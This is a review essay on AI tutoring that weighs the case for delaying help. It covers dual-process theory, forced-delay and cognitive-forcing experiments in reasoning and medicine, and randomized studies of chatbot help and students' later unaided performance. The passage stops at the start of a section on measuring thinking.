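# Immediate AI Feedback, Reflection, and the Case for Delay in AI Tutoring

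## Immediate and delayed help: the terms and the argument for delay

An AI tutor is a computer program that explains material, answers questions and comments on a learner's work. Most now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which composes replies to what a person types. Teaching software is much older than these models. Computer-assisted learning platforms offer videos, practice questions and worked solutions at low cost, but *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) points out that they usually cannot respond flexibly to what a student is thinking. A good human tutor can notice a misconception, ask a smaller question or get the student to try again. Few schools or families can pay for one tutor per student, but a language model could offer something like that conversation to any number of students at once.

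An AI tutor also replies within seconds. A teacher with thirty essays to mark returns them days later, and a student who got stuck on homework at nine in the evening used to stay stuck, or keep trying, until the next lesson. Those waits weren't designed to help the student, but they left some time in which the student had to think alone, and the worry is that AI tutors have removed it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) gives the usual version of this worry, that students ask a general chatbot for the answer and skip the struggle that learning requires. Oreopoulos and colleagues make the more balanced point that the same technology can explain a misconception or spare the student the need to think it through, depending on the tutor's design and how the student uses it. One proposed remedy is to deliberately restore some of the wait.

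### Three kinds of help

The phrase "immediate AI feedback" runs together three situations that differ in what the person has done before the help arrives.

In the strict sense, feedback is a comment on an answer the learner has already given, so even immediate feedback comes after an attempt. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), a report from a meeting of 50 scholars, describes the purpose of feedback as telling learners where they stand in relation to a goal and how to close the gap. The comment may just mark the answer right or wrong, or it may add an explanation, a hint or a worked example.

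A recommendation comes earlier, while the person still has a decision to make. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. In one version, a simulated AI displayed its suggestions and reasons along with the photograph. A person who sees the suggestion this early can agree with it without forming their own view. The typical failure is overreliance, which means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is wrong.

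The third situation is open access to an assistant, where the student decides when to ask and what to ask for. This is how students ordinarily use a chatbot. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) created a laboratory version in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, with a textbook chapter on the left half of the screen and an AI tutor on the right. With open access, one student may ask for a comment on a finished solution, another for the solution itself, and a third for the meaning of a word. Studies of comments on finished answers are therefore weak evidence about students who have not yet written anything.

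Educational psychologists met the same problem long before chatbots, in workbooks with the answers printed at the back. In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, a review of feedback research, Shute (2007) uses the term "presearch availability" for a learner's chance to find the answer before trying to work it out, and advises teachers and designers to prevent it. Open access to an AI tutor makes presearch availability the norm.

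### Two ways to delay

Under a timed delay, help stays locked until a set number of seconds, minutes or days has passed. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, people waited 30 seconds for a suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Fischer and colleagues had one group read alone for the first 10 minutes of a 25-minute study period. In language teaching, a delayed correction may come a week after the error.

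The reasons for delaying help by 30 seconds and by a week have little in common. A pause of seconds is meant to keep students from accepting help too quickly, so that slow, effortful thinking (System 2) can take over from quick, automatic thinking (System 1). A ten-minute delay gives them time to read a few pages. The case for waiting days rests on how memory works, and it can hold even if instant help doesn't replace any of the students' thinking.

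Researchers also disagree on when to start measuring the delay. Li, Ou and Lee (2025), in *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning*, list several incompatible conventions. Some researchers call a correction immediate if it comes during a task and delayed if it comes afterwards. Others measure from the error, and still others from the lesson that taught the rule. An automatic comment on an essay that a student finished a minute ago is delayed under the first convention and immediate under the second. The word "delayed" in a paper's title therefore means little without the interval and its starting point.

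An attempt-first rule withholds help until the person has committed to an answer, however long that takes. Buçinca and colleagues also tried this. People chose their ingredients unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. The argument for preferring this rule to a timer is that a fixed wait holds up people who have already done the thinking, while others may sit through it without starting. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for writing. In the study, a chatbot that would write text for the user became available only once a language model judged that the user's essay contained a position and a claim to support it. In a control condition, other writers got the chatbot at the same minute as a matched participant from the first group, regardless of what they had written themselves. Because the waiting times were the same, any difference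 between the two groups should come from tying access to the writer's own work.

A designer can also delay one form of help and leave the rest open. In Su and colleagues' study, writers could talk to a coaching version of the assistant from the start. Older tutoring programs often give hints in layers, from a gentle pointer to a "bottom-out" hint that contains the answer. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) applies that idea to language models, holding back the correct answer until after other comments. Designers must also decide who controls the pause. *Reflective Computing* (2026) notes that AI systems that slow people down usually impose the pause, and describes possible systems in which people choose whether the AI answers before they have formed a view, after it, or not at all. Buçinca and colleagues' third design gave people some of this control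 by putting the suggestion behind a button. People could press the button at once, so the design was neither a timed delay nor an attempt-first rule.

Interface researchers call many of these devices "cognitive forcing," meaning that they interrupt quick acceptance and make the person think when deciding. "Positive friction" is a looser term for small, deliberate slowdowns like these.

### Effort, and how help might displace it

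Delaying help is supposed to protect reflective engagement, which is a person's own effort to work out, check or explain an answer. Researchers cannot observe this effort directly, so they infer it from behaviour such as time spent, attempts, revisions and written explanations. All of these signs are fallible. A student who spends four minutes on a page may be reasoning or daydreaming, and five attempts may be five guesses. The scholars at Meyer and colleagues' meeting were also wary of relying on people's own reports of how hard they thought. They put more hope in logs of what students do after receiving a comment. They used the term feedback engagement for noticing a comment, judging whether it matters and deciding what to do about it. Reflective engagement is broader because it also includes the work a student does before receiving any comment.

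Crowding out occurs when help causes people to do less of their own thinking than they would have done without it. Economists use the same term for public spending that displaces private investment, and both uses compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A log of a student asking for the solution within five seconds doesn't establish crowding out, because without the help that student might have copied from a friend or given up. Comparing students who like AI tutors with students who avoid them doesn't establish it either, since the two groups may have differed in effort to begin with. Researchers need a comparison group, preferably randomly assigned, that works on the same task without the help. The help crowded out effort if the students who received it put in less of their own than the comparison group did.

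Fischer and colleagues model students as dividing limited study time between reading a text and chatting with a tutor. Many students enjoy chatting more, so the tutor may raise their total effort while lowering their reading. Whether they learn more then depends on how much they learn from a minute of chat compared with a minute of reading. The two can also support each other, because a student who has read a little asks better questions. In this model, crowding out means that chat substitutes for reading, which total time on task would not reveal. Measuring overreliance would not reveal it either, because overreliance concerns whether a person accepts bad suggestions, which can happen even when they think hard.

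### What to measure afterwards

A study of AI help can measure how well people do with the AI, on a test without it, and on a test days or weeks later. Papers often call the last of these a delayed test, which has nothing to do with delayed help, so "later test" is clearer.

These scores can disagree because a score with the AI reflects what the student and the software can do together, while an exam tests what the student can do alone. *Beyond Access* (2026), on a statistics course, warns against equating the two. A test taken without the AI removes the software's contribution, but the student may still be relying on something read ten minutes earlier. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of cramming, where a student does well the next morning but cannot use the material afterwards.

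Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Performance is what can be observed during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates for many reasons. The paper stresses that the two can move in opposite directions, because practice that produces many errors may also produce more learning. A tutor that removes errors from practice could therefore score very well on measures taken during practice even if its students learn less.

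Several recent experiments account for the distinction in their design. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested all of them unaided, immediately and a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues' later test in mathematics included both topics each student had practised and topics they had not.

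Help with decisions needs a different measure. A doctor who will always have the software does not need to do well without it, so the measure should be whether the final decision is right, especially when the software is wrong.

### One problem under three rules

Suppose Ana, who is thirteen, has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The answer is 17. Without realizing it, Ana usually multiplies the x by 3 but forgets to multiply the 4. On her own, she would write 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and get 9.

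With instant help, she types in the equation and gets a full solution. Each line makes sense as she reads it. She copies down 17, gets the mark and goes on to the next problem. Her error never comes up, so neither she nor the tutor detects it. She could instead have tried the problem on paper first and used the tutor to check her work.

The effect of a 30-second wait depends on what she does during it. If she starts on the problem, she may get as far as 3x − 4 before the solution appears, see 3x − 12 in its place and wonder why. If she picks up her phone, the result is the same as with instant help, but half a minute later. If she had already worked the problem through before asking, the wait only delays her.

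With an attempt-first rule, she has to enter an answer before the tutor will discuss the problem. She takes a minute and a half and enters 9. The tutor can now respond to her mistake by pointing out that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket. The rule changes the kind of help as well as its timing, because she gets a comment on her own work instead of reading someone else's. But she could type 1 just to get the tutor's help, and a classmate who has no idea how to begin would be stuck on the problem without learning anything.

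On the practice sheet, Ana scores best under instant help and worst under the attempt-first rule, where the sheet records a wrong answer. The better measure is whether she can solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 alone next week. If she still forgets to multiply the second number by 5, she will get 3 instead of 7.

### The argument for delay

The argument for building a delay into an AI tutor depends on four premises, and someone could accept any of them and reject the next.

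1. Instant help reduces the learner's own thinking. This is the claim of crowding out, and it concerns what students do when help is at hand, whatever they are free to do. It is false if students with an assistant read, attempt and check as much as students without one.

2. The lost thinking harms learning or decisions. Some effort teaches very little, such as twenty minutes spent hunting for a definition. Yan and colleagues, who worry a good deal about AI in education, accept that handing over part of a task can free working memory, the small mental store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Their fear is of handing over too much. Reduced effort is therefore not yet harm. The harm would have to appear in lower scores on a test without the AI, preferably a later one, or in more wrong suggestions accepted.

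3. A delay restores that thinking. A locked screen only creates an opportunity. Su and colleagues suspect that any benefit comes from the chance to form a view of one's own, and if they are right, a wait that people spend idly should achieve nothing. A delay also has rivals. The tutor that Oreopoulos and colleagues tested was designed to avoid giving direct answers and to offer structured support instead, which may protect the student's thinking with no wait at all.

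4. The gain exceeds the cost of waiting. The cost includes minutes, fewer problems per lesson, annoyance, and the students who leave for another chatbot that has no lock. It also falls unevenly, and most heavily on students who have already tried and on those who cannot start. A fair test gives everyone the same total study time, as Fischer and colleagues did, because a group that waits and then gets the full session with the tutor has simply studied for longer.

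## Fast and slow thinking

The hope that delaying AI feedback will get students thinking for themselves again rests on dual-process theory, which distinguishes a quick System 1 from an effortful System 2. System 1 often supplies an answer before a person has tried to work one out, while System 2 handles tasks such as long division. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), and Güss and Powell (2026) still count the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

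### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration is a puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Most people immediately think of the answer "10 cents". drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), a blog essay, quotes an explanation by Kahneman and his colleague Shane Frederick that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10. This gives 2x = 0.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

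*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) combined this puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? Each machine makes a widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, though many people say day 24. The arithmetic is easy, but of the 3,428 people who took the test, mostly American university students, 33% got no answers right and only 17% got all three.

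Frederick gave several reasons to think the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up right. Some had written 10 cents, crossed it out and put 5, and nobody had done the reverse. People also did much better on a puzzle with the same structure, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately, so people have to calculate (the bagel costs 12 cents). People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. This bears directly on delays, because the people who had made the mistake thought the puzzle easier and so had less reason to check their work.

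Researchers still disagree about whether the test measures a habit of reflection or ordinary skill with numbers, a dispute described in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020). The answer matters for delays because a pause might help students who lack the habit, but it can't make up for a lack of skill.

### Why a pause ought to help

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, favor the same version of the theory as Kahneman, which they call default-interventionist. System 1 produces a default answer, and the person may then accept it or use System 2 to check and replace it. On a rival view, both kinds of thinking run at the same time and the person settles any disagreement at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to keep waiting for the slow one. They also point out that System 2 depends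 on working memory, which is too limited to check everything, so people act on their defaults most of the time.

Under this model, a pause seems useful because the quick answer comes first, and people who can act on it immediately may do so before they start checking it. Checking takes time, so making them wait removes one obstacle to it.

Experiments in which people have to answer quickly support part of this argument. In one classic puzzle, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule. About 10% of people get it right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards named in the rule. Evans and Stanovich report that this tendency is stronger when people have to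 answer quickly or hold something else in memory.

Hurry can take away time that people need, but that doesn't mean waiting helps, since people who work at their own pace may already take all the time they can use. Evans and Stanovich also reject two assumptions that a designer of delays might make: that fast thinking must be System 1, and that System 2 always gets the answer right. They define System 2 as thinking that needs working memory and lets people reason about imagined situations. It is usually slow, but slowness isn't part of the definition. They now use the names "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing because "System 1" and "System 2" suggest two places in the brain, though the older names are still more familiar.

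### Answering twice

If System 2 corrects System 1, researchers should be able to observe the correction. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and others developed the two-response method to do this. People answer a problem quickly, then see it again and take as long as they like to answer. *Adieu Bias* (2024), a study of French speakers, used a strict form of the method. Participants first memorised a pattern of four dots in a grid, to keep their working memory busy, and then had 3 seconds to give their first answer. The first answer should reflect intuition, and any change in the second should reflect deliberation.

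Evans and Stanovich emphasize a finding from Thompson's experiments: the more strongly people feel that their first answer is right, the less time they spend rethinking it and the less often they change it. This happens even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so someone who is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to use extra time to question it.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used the method and found that many people who gave the right answer after thinking had already given it under time pressure. This happened even on the bat-and-ball puzzle, and it suggests that deliberation confirmed these people's correct intuitions.

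Lawson and colleagues' results leave more room for reflection to correct errors. They asked one group of online participants to answer twelve problems about probability and statistics twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after reflection. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, a net correction of about one wrong first answer in six. In a small pilot with the bat and ball problem, 8 of 88 people were right at first and 28 at the end, so at least 20 of the 28 reached the right answer only on the second attempt. The other 60 were still wrong after reflecting. The pilot set no time limit or memory task for the first answer, so it was a looser test than Bago and De Neys's. Even so, *Slower is not always better* (2017), a study of response times, also found that correct answers to this puzzle took longer than the 10-cent answer.

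Neither result shows that a pause improves on ordinary thinking, because the first answer was rushed. In Lawson and colleagues' study, people who answered once at their own pace got 58.9% right, almost exactly the score of the group that answered twice. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, found the same pattern on a five-question test. Average scores rose from about 1.6 on the first answer to 2.1 on the second, while people who weren't rushed scored 2.2. Answering a second time seems only to have undone the harm of rushing.

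### Forced delays without any AI

Isler and Yilmaz also ran the most direct test of a timed delay. They randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 conditions of roughly 200 people each. Everyone took the same test, which consisted of the three Cognitive Reflection Test questions and two other reasoning problems. One of these asked whether it follows that roses are living things if all living things need water and roses need water. (It doesn't, though the conclusion happens to be true.)

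In the delay conditions, people couldn't submit an answer until 10 or 20 seconds had passed, and the screen displayed the advice "Carefully consider your answer." Other groups either explained each answer in at least one sentence or earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Two groups had training first. In the short version, people tried three questions that illustrate common errors and then saw the right answers. In the long version, they also read an explanation of each error and wrote four sentences on what they had learned. The table compares each group with the controls in standard deviations (sd), a measure of how much scores vary.

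| Condition | Median seconds per question | Difference from controls (sd) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, at their own pace | 17–19 | – |
| 5-second limit | 7 | −0.46 |
| 10-second limit | 9 | −0.38 |
| 10-second forced delay | 20 | −0.01 |
| 20-second forced delay | 28 | +0.02 |
| Payment for correct answers | 21 | +0.18 |
| Written justification | 78 | +0.19 |
| Short training | 23 | +0.31 |
| Long training | 25 | +0.58 |

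Neither forced delay improved scores, even though the 20-second lock slowed people by about 10 seconds. The 10-second lock hardly changed behaviour, because people already took 17 to 19 seconds over a question without a lock. People with long training spent slightly less time on each question than those under the 20-second lock but scored more than half a standard deviation above the controls, so how people used their time mattered far more than how much they had.

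Isler and Yilmaz found that people with a 20-second delay did better than people with a 5-second limit by 0.48 sd, but the whole gap came from the time limit making people do worse. Without control groups, they could have reported that the delay helped. Many earlier experiments compared only delay with time pressure.

The gains from the other methods also call for some caution. Payment and written justification had small benefits, and when Isler and Yilmaz compared each method with the two control groups separately, it was clearly better than only one of them. Training came minutes before a test full of similar traps, and every screen reminded participants to reconsider their first answer, so the 0.58 gain may be weak evidence of how they would do a month later. Participants also had no outside source of answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about people's own first guesses, and a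 student waiting for an AI tutor's solution is in a somewhat different position.

Isler and Yilmaz had used a lock, but Lawson and colleagues instead told participants to reflect deeply. These participants took longer than the controls and got 61.6% of the twelve problems right, 2.7 percentage points more than the controls' 58.9%. People told to give their first answer got 52.2% right, 6.7 points below the controls. The 2.7-point gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for who already knew the relevant rules.

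### Doctors told to slow down

The phrase "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine. Emergency physicians, notably Pat Croskerry, attributed many wrong diagnoses to quick, intuitive thinking, in which a doctor sees a familiar pattern, settles on a diagnosis and stops looking. They proposed cognitive forcing strategies, rules that make a doctor stop and consider alternatives where a known bias is likely. One example is a diagnostic time-out, a planned pause to ask what else the illness could be. *Diagnostic Reboot* (2021) proposes a structured rethink for hospital patients but acknowledges that evidence from real wards is lacking.

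In most trials with written cases, slowing down has not made doctors' diagnoses more accurate. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) studied second-year residents (doctors still in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told some to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% longer on each case but was no more accurate. One plausible reason is that the residents' first impressions came from years of training, whereas most people have had no practice with puzzles about bats and widgets.

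A checklist fared no better in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019). The checklist, built around the word SLOW, asked doctors and medical students whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. Users had to complete it after each of ten cases before moving on. They averaged 2.8 correct answers, against 3.1 in the group without the checklist. The trial was weak, since only 76 of about 300 recruits gave usable answers and the researchers had wanted 168. The checklist group didn't take significantly longer than the other group, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had simply clicked through the questions, which is a risk for designers of similar tools. In separate interviews, doctors who tried the tool felt it made them more thoughtful and more accurate.

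A third approach, guided reflection, asks doctors to write down alternative diagnoses and look for evidence for and against each. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tried a short and a long version on 186 students and found no benefit over first impressions, although they note that other recent studies had found one. The evidence for structured reflection is therefore mixed. Simply telling doctors to slow down has a poor record, and *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) also concludes that such instructions have brought little benefit.

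Taking longer isn't always a sign of better thinking. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), an experiment with 117 residents, correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129. People take longer over cases they find hard, so this doesn't show that speed makes doctors accurate, but it does suggest that a long pause may be a sign that someone is lost.

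### Do the two systems exist?

Some psychologists think the theory itself is mistaken. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) attack the usual description, in which one kind of thinking is intentional, controllable, conscious and demanding, and the other is none of these. They argue that nobody has shown that these features go together. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts one of their examples, the bat-and-ball problem. The 10-cent answer is usually attributed to System 1, but it doesn't fit the description of System 1. It is uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think first of 8 cents or 13 instead. It is also intentional, because nobody thinks of 10 cents without meaning to solve the puzzle.

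*The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson, 2018) replies that Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism targets an outdated list of features. It argues that a dual-process theory needs only one feature to separate the two types of thinking, which for Evans and Stanovich is whether the thinking requires working memory. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh respond that a defining feature that isn't correlated with any other feature predicts nothing. They also quote four of the five authors describing the two types with the same old lists of features.

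The rejoinder would be decisive against anyone who gave up every connection between the features, but Evans and Stanovich still kept some in 2013. They expected effortful thinking to go with right answers on unfamiliar problems, among people with the ability and motivation to solve them, and they expected the link to weaken elsewhere. Experiments can test this theory. But it supports a delay much less than the popular version does, because it holds that slowness often accompanies good reasoning, not that it causes it.

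De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, makes a criticism from within the field that may matter more for delays. He found no solid support for the belief that only slow thinking can produce some answers. That belief also makes it hard to explain why anyone ever starts to think slowly. On the default-interventionist model, people switch to System 2 when something seems wrong with their first answer. But if only System 2 could produce the right answer, they would have nothing to compare the first answer with until they had already switched. De Neys concludes that the leading accounts of the switch fail because they rest on this belief. He proposes instead that intuition can produce more than one answer, and that people start to deliberate when two of them compete. If he is right, a person with a single strong wrong intuition will feel no conflict and may wait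 through a 20-second lock without reconsidering it.

### Time, motive and knowledge

Evans and Stanovich expect people to override a first answer only when a problem is difficult and new to them and they are motivated to think about it. They cite an experiment in which people of higher ability set aside their beliefs and followed the logic of an argument only when the experimenters told them to reason logically. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire called Need for Cognition. A timed delay doesn't provide this motivation, so when Buçinca and colleagues made people wait for an AI's suggestion, they were relying on people to start thinking on their own.

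Motivation isn't enough either. Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi in which Benjamin Enke and others offered people about a month's salary for correct answers. People evidently tried harder, since they took much longer over the problems, but they did hardly any better on most of the tasks. Only on the Cognitive Reflection Test did they improve much, with the share of correct answers rising from about 35% to 48%. Lawson and colleagues argue that this is because most people can do the sums in at least one of the test's questions, whereas the other tasks required rules that many people didn't know.

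Their own study measured this kind of knowledge. At least a day before the main problems, participants answered simple questions that tested the same rules without a tempting wrong answer. One asked them to rank how likely it was that Sally's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that it had Bluetooth speakers and was green. The combination can't be the most likely. In the control group, people who missed both simple questions about a rule solved 26.5% of the hard problems that tested it, compared with 68.5% for people who got both right. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, so some of the gap may come from general ability. They found no sign that the instruction to reflect helped people who knew the rule more than people who didn't. Knowing the rule and having time to apply it may still not be enough if nothing in the problem brings the rule to mind.

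Ana turns 3(x − 4) into 3x − 4 because she has learned the rule wrongly, not because she is rushing. If the screen locks for 30 seconds, she can check her work, multiply out the bracket the same way and get 9 again. Lawson and colleagues expect this of anyone who lacks the rule, since slow thinking may just make such people apply the wrong method more carefully. Ana needs a person or program to look at what she wrote and ask her what happened to the 4.

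## Whether instant AI help displaces a learner's own effort

Isler and Yilmaz's 20-second lock did not help people solving puzzles alone, but unlike students with a chatbot, those people had no answer waiting when the lock ended. The argument for delay has two premises, that students think less for themselves when an answer is within easy reach and that they learn less as a result. Several teams have tested these premises by giving an AI assistant to some randomly chosen people and then testing everyone without it. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what the assistant provided on request and what the test then required.

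### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about fifty whole classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise with or without AI. In each of four 90-minute mathematics lessons, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to try in both.

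Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chat window running GPT-4, which the researchers had told to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The remaining classes had a guarded tutor that looked the same but ran on much longer instructions. It had to ask what the student had done and hold back help until the student showed some work. It could then give small hints, but never the full solution. Teachers also gave the tutor the right answer to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. For a problem that asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the tutor was set up to warn students who gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

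The textbook classes averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. Plain GPT-4 raised that to about 42, a gain of 48%, and the guarded tutor raised it to about 65, more than double the textbook average. On the exam, the textbook classes averaged 32. Students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored about 27, which is 17% lower, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had practised with the guarded tutor scored the same as the textbook classes.

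Plain GPT-4 was also often wrong. Bastani and colleagues sent it the message students used most, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. The marks suggest that students copied its answers without reading them closely, and they don't support the explanation that students failed the exam because they had learned bad methods. On practice problems where GPT-4's reasoning was often faulty, its users lost marks but showed no clear extra loss on the matching exam problems. They also lost about as many practice marks to its arithmetic errors, which teenagers should be able to catch, as to its faulty reasoning.

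University students showed a similar but smaller gap. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 volunteers in a Carnegie Mellon course on logic and proof writing. They randomly assigned 75 to get access to AI help after the first midterm and 78 to get it after the second. The help included a chatbot instructed to give hints rather than finished proofs, and a separate tool that commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

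While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the other group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5. After adjusting for first midterm scores, Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of early access at −2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −5.6 to +0.7. Any exam benefit was therefore tiny, and a loss of several points is possible. The course didn't restrict other software for homework, so some of the waiting students may have used a chatbot anyway, which would make the measured difference between the groups too small.

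### Giving up once the help is gone

Someone who copies an answer misses a bit of practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also become less willing to keep trying. They recruited 354 American adults online and gave them 15 fraction problems, starting with simple sums and building up to problems such as ((2/3 + 1/4) × 6/7) ÷ 3/5. For the first 12 problems, about half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so typing "answer?" got a correct answer at once. Then the sidebar disappeared and everyone did the last three problems alone.

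Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their scores and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try. While people had GPT-5, they solved more problems and skipped fewer than the unaided group. But on the last three problems they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the unaided group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The researchers' exclusion rule probably exaggerated those gaps. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because such people presumably couldn't do fractions. But a person with GPT-5 could pass that check without knowing any fractions. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 people with GPT-5, so the GPT-5 group kept more of its weak participants.

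Liu and colleagues saw the problem and ran the experiment again with 667 people. This time they based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone did beforehand without help. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the other group lost GPT-5, in case the change of screen put people off. The gap shrank to 0.20 sd, with people who had used GPT-5 getting 71% of the last problems right and the others 77%. The GPT-5 group skipped 10% of these problems and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The repeat confirms a modest loss of accuracy but is weak evidence that people gave up more often.

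Missed practice, as well as reduced effort, could explain the loss of accuracy on fractions. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice, where the unaided group had to work it out by hand.

Missed practice is a less likely explanation for the result of their reading experiment. In it, 201 people answered eight multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts. One group had GPT-5 available for the first five questions but not the last three, and the other worked alone throughout. On the last three, the GPT-5 group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the other group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. Five questions can hardly teach anyone to read better, and the test used new texts, so the 13-point gap probably reflects how hard people tried.

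Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more of a burden. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They tested neither idea. They gave the test immediately, to paid volunteers who faced no penalty for skipping, so the slump might last for hours or for months.

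### An experiment in which access helped

Contractor and Reyes found that students given an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards learned more than students without one. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a short introductory text. Students assigned to AI also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open in the browser and could use it however they liked. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the library website.

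The students with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 sd) above the comparison group's 56.3% on a five-question test taken immediately afterwards without any aids. (Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 6.3 points in an earlier draft that covered 210 students.) About a week later, 204 of the students answered ten new questions and wrote another essay on the same topic, all without AI. Both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group still scored 5.1 points above the comparison group's 49.5%. Graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to also scored the AI group's unaided essays about 0.4 points out of ten higher for style and for relevance to the question. The gain in overall essay quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

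Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for at most 2.2 of the 6.7 points in the first result. Proctors' notes and students' own reports showed that about 5% of the comparison group broke the rules on the immediate test, and the rate was nearly 13 percentage points higher among students with AI access.

The table compares unaided scores, in percent, across these experiments. For the Turkish and Middlebury students, the figure after AI is the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect.

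| Experiment | What people could get on request | Score after AI | Score without AI | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Full solutions | 27 | 32 | Same lesson |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Hints | 32 | 32 | Same lesson |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Full solutions | 57 | 74 | Minutes later |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | Full solutions | 71 | 77 | Minutes later |
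| Liu and colleagues, reading questions | Full solutions | 76 | 89 | Minutes later |
| Chen and colleagues, proofs | Hints, and comments on attempts | 70 | 72 | Next midterm |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topic | Anything ChatGPT would write | 63 | 56 | Minutes later |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topic | Anything ChatGPT would write | 55 | 50 | A week later |

### Who measured the thinking

Most of these researchers inferred the lost effort from lower scores. Such scores are a reason to suspect that people thought less, but they don't measure thinking.

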